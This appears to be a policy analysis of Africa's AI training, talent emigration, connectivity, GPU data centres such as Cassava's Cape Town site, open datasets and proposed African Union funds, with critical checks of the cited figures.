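The Responsible AI Lab (RAIL) is part of Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. AI4D funds it, and the French embassy has added €1.03 million for work on agriculture, health, energy and education. FCDO's office in Ghana pays separately for policy work. Google collaborates with the lab on projects, but FCDO does not give the value of Google's contribution. On the published figures, the lab is mainly a partnership between the university and foreign governments.

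Seventeen researchers at the lab are developing devices for people with disabilities, including a wheelchair that uses AI and aids for people with impaired sight or hearing. They receive research money and computing power, and they work with the university's department of disability studies. One of the lab's doctoral students, Amina Salifu, studies how to classify accents and trains female software developers. The lab has published recordings of people across Ghana reading the same three texts, along with leaf photographs for identifying crop diseases. Users downloaded its datasets 513 times in the year to March 2025.

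FCDO does not report where RAIL's students go afterwards. When AI4D's partners met in Kigali in August 2025, IDRC again described the laboratories as training students and researchers, but gave no numbers (IDRC, *Kigali roundtable spotlights responsible artificial intelligence for development partnerships*, 2025). Two winners of the Indaba's thesis prize have stayed. Andati is now a postdoctoral fellow at Rhodes and the South African Radio Astronomy Observatory, and Tasse is a lecturer at Witwatersrand. Both found posts at South African institutions, though prizewinners are hardly typical.

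A project at Witwatersrand and the research facility iThemba LABS has a more direct commercial partner, the internet provider Evotel. The team built air-quality sensors for about $100 each, installed 30 around Johannesburg and planned 120 more. Evotel agreed to let the team use its infrastructure to extend the sensor network nationwide, which is useful and costs the company little but does not fund salaries.

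### Volunteers and governments

Much of Africa's AI training happens outside government programmes. Sixty-seven volunteers organised the 2025 Indaba. Its 44 smaller national events, called IndabaX, drew some 6,000 people and received an average grant of about $2,000 each. Grants came to about $15 per person, not counting local sponsorship and unpaid work. Gabon, Seychelles, South Sudan and São Tomé and Príncipe joined in a single year. Another volunteer-led body, Data Science Africa, had 351 participants at its summer school and workshop in Ibadan, according to its *Annual Activity Report for 2025*.

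On its website *AI Talent in Africa*, GSMA claims that open-source communities, whose programmers share and improve each other's code, build practical skills "faster than any formal training programme". It gives no comparison there to support this. The claim is plausible for skills such as adapting an existing model, which a motivated student can start immediately, while a university may need years to approve a new course. Communities can also grow into lasting research groups. Masakhane, which works on African languages, came out of Indaba workshops, as did groups in health, climate and computer vision.

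The evidence for lasting effects is weaker. Attendees rated the Indaba 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their study or work plans, but the organisers concede that nobody had systematically measured its long-term results. Only about a third of applicants attend, so those who do may have been heading for good careers anyway. The organisers now plan to survey attendees again after six and twelve months. This should help a little, but without a comparison group it will still be hard to separate the event's effect from the quality of the people selected.

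The main objection is that volunteers cannot supply salaries, permanent posts or laboratories. Techsoma, summarising a report that praises the communities, says a lack of resources holds them back. Three of the 47 IndabaX events planned for 2025 did not take place because of organisational or funding problems. Many attendees find thesis supervisors through the Indaba, but universities employ those supervisors. The objection seems decisive for doctorates, because a student needs several years of supervision and an income. For short practical courses, a government with little money would probably do better to fund the communities than to build a rival programme.

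### Emigration

The AU's press release *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025) states that Africa has 3% of the world's AI talent and that emigration continues to reduce it. The press release does not cite a source or define talent. The figure may come from data on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The AU's draft strategy put Africa's share of GitHub users at about 2.7% in 2020. If so, the 3% covers programmers of every kind and does not measure doctorates.

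Other widely repeated figures are no better. Genesis Analytics wrote that Africa loses 70,000 people a year to brain drain, but the figure is based on migration data from 2015–16 and isn't specific to AI. The same number appears in a report by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University Africa, next to an estimate that the continent has 5,000 AI professionals (MEA Tech Watch, *Africa's Youth and Entrepreneurs Poised to Drive AI Leapfrogging*). The first number is fourteen times the second, so they can't both describe AI professionals.

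In December 2025 Kenya's digital minister, Margaret Ndung'u, said that African AI postgraduates were ten times more likely than European ones to fill data analyst jobs in the global north. She cited IDRC research, according to TechTrends' *Africa's ICT Day Places Sharp Focus on Continent's Paltry 2.5% Share* (2025). The claim is probably a garbled version of a Genesis Analytics finding, which estimated that there were 200 African AI postgraduates for every data analyst job advertised on LinkedIn, compared with 20 in Europe. That ratio reflects the shortage of jobs at home rather than how many people left.

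Even the correct version is rough, because it relies on the 3% assumption and on a website that many African employers may not use. But GSMA's data also suggest a mismatch between skills and jobs. West Africa produces 53% of the continent's shared AI code but has 21% of its AI job adverts, while North Africa has 37% of the adverts. If the main constraint is a lack of jobs, training more people could simply lead more of them to leave. Genesis Analytics also warns that spending only on advanced skills would add to graduate unemployment. Its forecasts for 2024 to 2030 range from a surplus of about 42,000 AI graduates to a shortage of about 83,000, depending on how quickly employers adopt the technology.

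Genesis Analytics recommends contracts that rotate African staff through companies' foreign offices on condition that they return. GSMA proposes to reconnect a quarter of the African AI professionals working abroad by 2035. That target can't be judged without an estimate of how many there are, and these figures do not include one.

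## Progress on connectivity, computing power, data and funding

More than four in ten Africans now use the internet, and a private company has opened a large GPU data centre in Cape Town. Public money for AI is much scarcer. The African Union and its agency have proposed funds ranging from $100 million to $60 billion, but these are still only proposals.

### Internet access

According to AfriqueITNews' *Connectivité : L'Afrique reste la région la moins connectée au monde* (2026), the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, puts internet use in Africa at 42% in 2026, up from 27% in 2020. If the rise was steady, the figure was about 29.5% in 2021, when the panel's report came out. At that rate of 2.5 percentage points a year, Africa would need about 14 years to reach the current world average of 76%.

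Comparisons over shorter periods are unreliable because the ITU revises its estimates for earlier years whenever it gets better data (ITU, 2026). An ITU (2025) study of Africa put the share of people online at 38% for 2024, while ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put it at 36% for the following year. Neither the fall from 38% to 36% nor the rise from 36% to 42% reflects one year's change in internet use. The ITU's figures for Africa also exclude Egypt, Morocco and several other AU members, which it counts among the Arab States, where 70% of people were online in 2025. The share across all AU members is therefore probably somewhat above 42%.

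Most Africans who are offline live within reach of a network. Mobile broadband covers 92% of the population, but only 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own, according to allAfrica's (2026) report on GSMA's Digital Africa Index. GSMA blames this gap between coverage and use on the cost of devices, weak digital skills and a shortage of local content. The 28% is lower than the ITU's figure partly because it leaves out people who borrow a phone or use a shared computer. A government that wants to follow the panel's advice on connectivity would now probably achieve more by making phones and data cheaper than by building masts. Hundreds of millions of Africans also still have no electricity at home.

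People who are online also need enough affordable data to do AI work. In the least developed countries, most of which are African, a basic mobile data package costs 6.1% of average income, against an international target of 2%. The average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries carries 3.4 gigabytes a month. A fairly small language model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes up about 16 gigabytes in its usual form, so downloading it once would use nearly five months of that data. A student can use a chatbot on a phone but needs a university connection to adapt a model.

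### Cape Town, from announcement to use

The clearest progress on computing power is a data centre owned by Cassava Technologies, the company of the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. Cassava calls it an "AI factory", the chipmaker Nvidia's term for a data centre designed to train and run AI. When Masiyiwa announced it in March 2025, Cassava planned to install the computers in South Africa by June, according to ITWeb Africa's *Cassava to equip data centres with NVIDIA tech*.

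It took about a year longer. In November 2025 Cassava said it would rent out GPUs, but ITWeb Brainstorm noted that the company had not announced prices, and saw little evidence of much AI work in any African data centre that year. In March 2026 the company was still "deploying" the site, according to its *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. In May its head for South Africa and Botswana, Ziaad Suleman, told ITWeb that the site would go live soon and add services over four to six weeks.

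In June 2026 the system ranked 36th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, with a measured speed of 77.8 petaflops (77.8 million billion calculations a second). DailyNews' *Cassava supercomputer ranked 36th on TOP500 list* (2026) described it in October as fully operational, with African and foreign customers, but gave no source. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) says Bloomberg reported a month later that it was running at full capacity. The benchmark result and the two news reports are enough to grade the site as operating.

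TOP500 does not list the number of GPUs, but the core count gives a good estimate. Each server of this model has eight GPUs and two 48-core processors. If each GPU's 132 processing units count as cores, as is usual on the list, a server has 1,152 cores. The listed total of 285,696 cores is then exactly 248 servers, or 1,984 GPUs.

That is a lot for Africa, but the largest AI companies use hundreds of thousands. The ranking is inflated because entry is voluntary and many operators of large AI clusters don't take part. It is also based on high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for simulating weather than for training neural networks.

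It is unclear how much African researchers benefit. The GPUs could be at full capacity because universities have rented them, or because banks and foreign companies have. According to IT-Online, Masiyiwa said that most of the continent's universities "already have access to Cassava's compute", but the GPU service was still a plan at the time. He may have meant that Cassava's network reaches the universities, which would not give researchers time on a GPU.

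### Where the GPUs are and who owns them

In May 2025 the AU Commission's deputy chair, Selma Malika Haddadi, said Africa had 1% of the world's AI computing power, according to the African Union. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Africa had less than 1% of the world's AI data centres. The second figure seems to be a share of sites, not computing power, so the two don't show whether Africa's position has changed. Both are far below Africa's share of the world's population, which is almost a fifth.

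More capacity is on the way, if the companies carry out their plans.

| Project | Companies | Size | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | Cassava | About 1,984 GPUs (estimated) | Operating |
| AI cloud in South Africa | Stratos Lab, Ecoblox, Digital Parks Africa | Over 400 GPUs | Announced |
| Johannesburg | Cassava | 20 megawatts | Announced |
| Egypt | Cassava, Vodafone Business, Elsewedy Electric | $1 billion for the whole project | Announced |
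| South Africa and Nigeria | MTN and an investor based in the United Arab Emirates | Sites in two countries | Announced |

Cassava billed the Cape Town site as Africa's first AI factory, but the South African technology group Altron had opened one with Nvidia months earlier, in October 2025. The largest plan is in Morocco. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a 500-megawatt site near Casablanca, 25 times the size of the one Cassava wants in Johannesburg. At that size, getting enough electricity could be as hard as getting the chips. Nvidia's confirmation is a good sign, but Nvidia sells the chips and so has an interest in promoting the project.

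Announcements also use units that are easy to misread. Moyo (2026) reported in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* that the partners in the South African cloud project expect 7.2 exaflops, or 7,200 petaflops, from their GPUs. This looks more than 90 times as fast as the Cape Town system, with about a fifth as many GPUs. The chips are newer, but most of the difference is almost certainly because manufacturers quote AI speeds for very low-precision arithmetic, while TOP500 uses high-precision arithmetic. The number and model of GPUs give a better comparison.

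Companies lead every project in the table, and none is the African supercomputer that the panel proposed. The advantage of private ownership is that the owners bear the losses if customers don't come, but they will build where customers can pay. Suleman named Nigeria, Kenya, Morocco and Egypt as possible next locations and said the rollout would depend on demand, investment and capacity. On that basis, a GPU data centre in Chad or Malawi is a long way off.

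Cassava hopes to install 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs across the continent, but the expansion is not yet funded. In November 2026 the company was in talks with investors in the Middle East and the United States to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for chips.

### Renting, sharing and owning

An Nvidia GPU rents for about $10 an hour in South Africa, which the University of Cape Town's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa's AI factories* calls a premium price. At that rate, one GPU would cost about $7,300 for a month. Eight for two weeks, a plausible experiment for a doctoral thesis, would cost nearly $27,000. The average grant to a national IndabaX event, about $2,000, would rent one GPU for just over eight days.

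Whether a university should rent or buy GPUs depends mainly on how much it would use them. As a rough estimate from Cassava's plans, if $1 billion paid for 12,500 GPUs, each would cost $80,000, including its share of the networks and other equipment. If renting costs $10 an hour, a buyer would recover that price after 8,000 hours of use, not counting electricity and staff. That would take 11 months if the GPU ran constantly. If it ran a quarter of the time, it would take more than three and a half years, and by then newer chips will have made it much less valuable. The $80,000 estimate is probably high, but even at half that price a small department with two or three AI students would do better to rent.

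This is also the best argument for a shared regional centre. Researchers in ten countries can keep a machine busy when those in one country can't, and the centre can go where electricity is cheap and reliable. Cape Town's servers need around 2.5 megawatts before cooling, a heavy load for a campus that runs on diesel generators during power cuts. AUDA-NEPAD favours such centres in the Roadmap. In AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of an agreement signed in Kigali that April, African ministers promised regional data centres linked by a fast continental network. They also promised affordable high-performance computing for universities, but did not say what price would count as affordable.

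A regional centre also has political risks. The host country could favour its own researchers, or cut others off in a dispute. Health ministries may not be allowed to send patient records abroad. A national facility avoids these problems, and it also trains local engineers to run large computers, which renting does not. These are good reasons for South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria or Morocco to have their own, because they have enough researchers to use one, while most AU members don't.

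Renting computing power from a foreign cloud company is quick and requires no construction, but the bill is usually in dollars and the data may leave the country. Lacina Koné, the head of the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa, argued against this dependence at a conference in Oslo. He said that more than 1,000 African start-ups rely on foreign AI models, and that nobody can take data back out of a model once it has been used for training (Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025)). His second point is right in practice, although some providers agree by contract not to train on customers' data.

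Local data centres solve only part of this problem. A start-up that runs an openly available model in Cape Town can keep its data in Africa, which matters for medical or government work. But the start-up still depends on Nvidia's chips, and both Nvidia and Google are shareholders in Cassava. A government that wanted full independence would have to make its own chips, and no African country is close to doing so.

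It makes sense for most universities to rent computing power now and negotiate the price together. Regional centres could follow once there is enough demand to keep them in use. Buying a national supercomputer first to create demand risks leaving an expensive machine idle.

### Data

The panel wanted Africans to build their own datasets and governments to publish theirs. Researchers have made progress on building datasets. *AI Hub for Sustainable Development*, a plan that the UN Development Programme drew up with Italy's G7 presidency, uses the language-research community Masakhane as its case study on data. Masakhane's MasakhaNER 2.0 dataset marks the names of people, places and organisations in news text in 20 African languages. For another dataset, AfriSenti, speakers of 14 languages labelled more than 110,000 tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Researchers can download both.

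These datasets are useful for testing a model or adapting it to a task, but they are far too small to train a large language model from scratch. At about 20 words a tweet, AfriSenti has roughly two million words, while developers train large models on trillions. A team that wants a good model in Hausa or Yoruba therefore usually starts with one trained mostly on English and other languages with plenty of data. This is another form of the dependence that worries Koné, and adding GPUs would not end it.

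Adapting a small model to AfriSenti takes a few hours of GPU time, which costs tens of dollars at South African prices. Koné argued in Oslo that Africa is looking for the most useful AI rather than the most powerful. If he is right, a limited research budget may be better spent on improving data than on a large computer.

Governments have so far mainly made promises about their data. In Kigali, the ministers promised to set up a framework for open African datasets and models covering health, agriculture, education and climate, with common formats so that developers can combine records from different countries. The framework is similar to the continental open data project that the panel proposed in 2021, but four years after that proposal it had only been announced.

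### Public funds

The Roadmap's two funds, $100 million for grants and $200 million for investment, would each last five years. Start-ups would receive 70% of the grants and researchers 30%. The researchers' share comes to $6 million a year, or about $109,000 for each of the 55 member states. At $10 an hour, that would keep one GPU running all year and a second for about three months. It could instead fund a few doctoral students, but not a centre of excellence.

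The panel cited a five-year Canadian programme with a budget of C$125 million, which the Roadmap mistakenly gives in US dollars. The budget was worth about US$94 million at the time, or about US$19 million a year, three times what the Roadmap offers researchers in the whole of Africa.

Dividing the money equally would waste most of it. If the AU pooled the $6 million and spent it all on computing, it could rent about 68 GPUs around the clock, and probably more with a bulk discount. Researchers across the continent could then apply for time on them. This would be a useful service that the AU might be able to afford, and nobody would have to build a data centre.

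The investment fund would buy shares in AI companies and lend to them. In the main text, AUDA-NEPAD says the fund should also pay for research and digital infrastructure, but the annex with the amounts mentions only companies. The annex gives neither fund a budget for data centres. Together, the two funds amount to less than a third of what Cassava wants to raise, mostly for chips.

The annex proposes both funds but names no contributor to either. Elsewhere AUDA-NEPAD suggests national technology budgets and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. A heading about finance mentions the African Development Bank, but the actions listed under it give the bank no task or amount. Of the three grades used here, the funds qualify as "announced" at best.

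Two months after AUDA-NEPAD published the Roadmap, the AU, Smart Africa and 52 countries promised a $60 billion "Africa AI Fund" in the Kigali declaration. The fund would be 200 times the size of the Roadmap's two funds combined and would finance infrastructure, companies, training and research. Every AU member except the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic signed the declaration, which gives it more political weight than anything the panel published.

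But the declaration only announces the fund, which will not be funded until contributions are signed. It does not set a deadline or specify how much each government would pay. $60 billion is nearly 2% of the combined GDP of the African free trade area, so governments alone could hardly raise it soon. The declaration calls for "leveraging" public, private and philanthropic money, so the total could include investments that companies would have made anyway, such as the $1 billion project in Egypt. The fund could therefore report large sums even if no government paid for a single doctoral student.

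Governments have found it easier to write AI policies than to pay for them. Speakers in Oslo counted 19 African countries with national AI strategies by June 2025, while the AU had counted six a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from a looser definition. The speakers' main complaint was that little was being done to carry out these strategies.

### Start-up investment

Private investors have favoured a few countries. Start-ups in just four of the AU's 55 members, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt, raised over 83% of the money that went to African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, according to Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy. One large deal can greatly change a quarterly figure, so the exact share means little. But Cassava's plans cover the same four countries, plus Morocco, which suggests that the concentration is real.

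The concentration of private investment is mostly a sensible response to where the customers, engineers and reliable electricity are, but it will widen the gaps between AU members, which is a problem for the AU. Public money could go where private investors don't. The G7 hub is better spread on paper, with seven of its nine priority countries outside the leading four: Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Morocco, Mozambique, the Republic of Congo and Tunisia. However, UNDP designed the hub to attract companies and coordinate their work, so those countries will still have to convince investors that there is a market.
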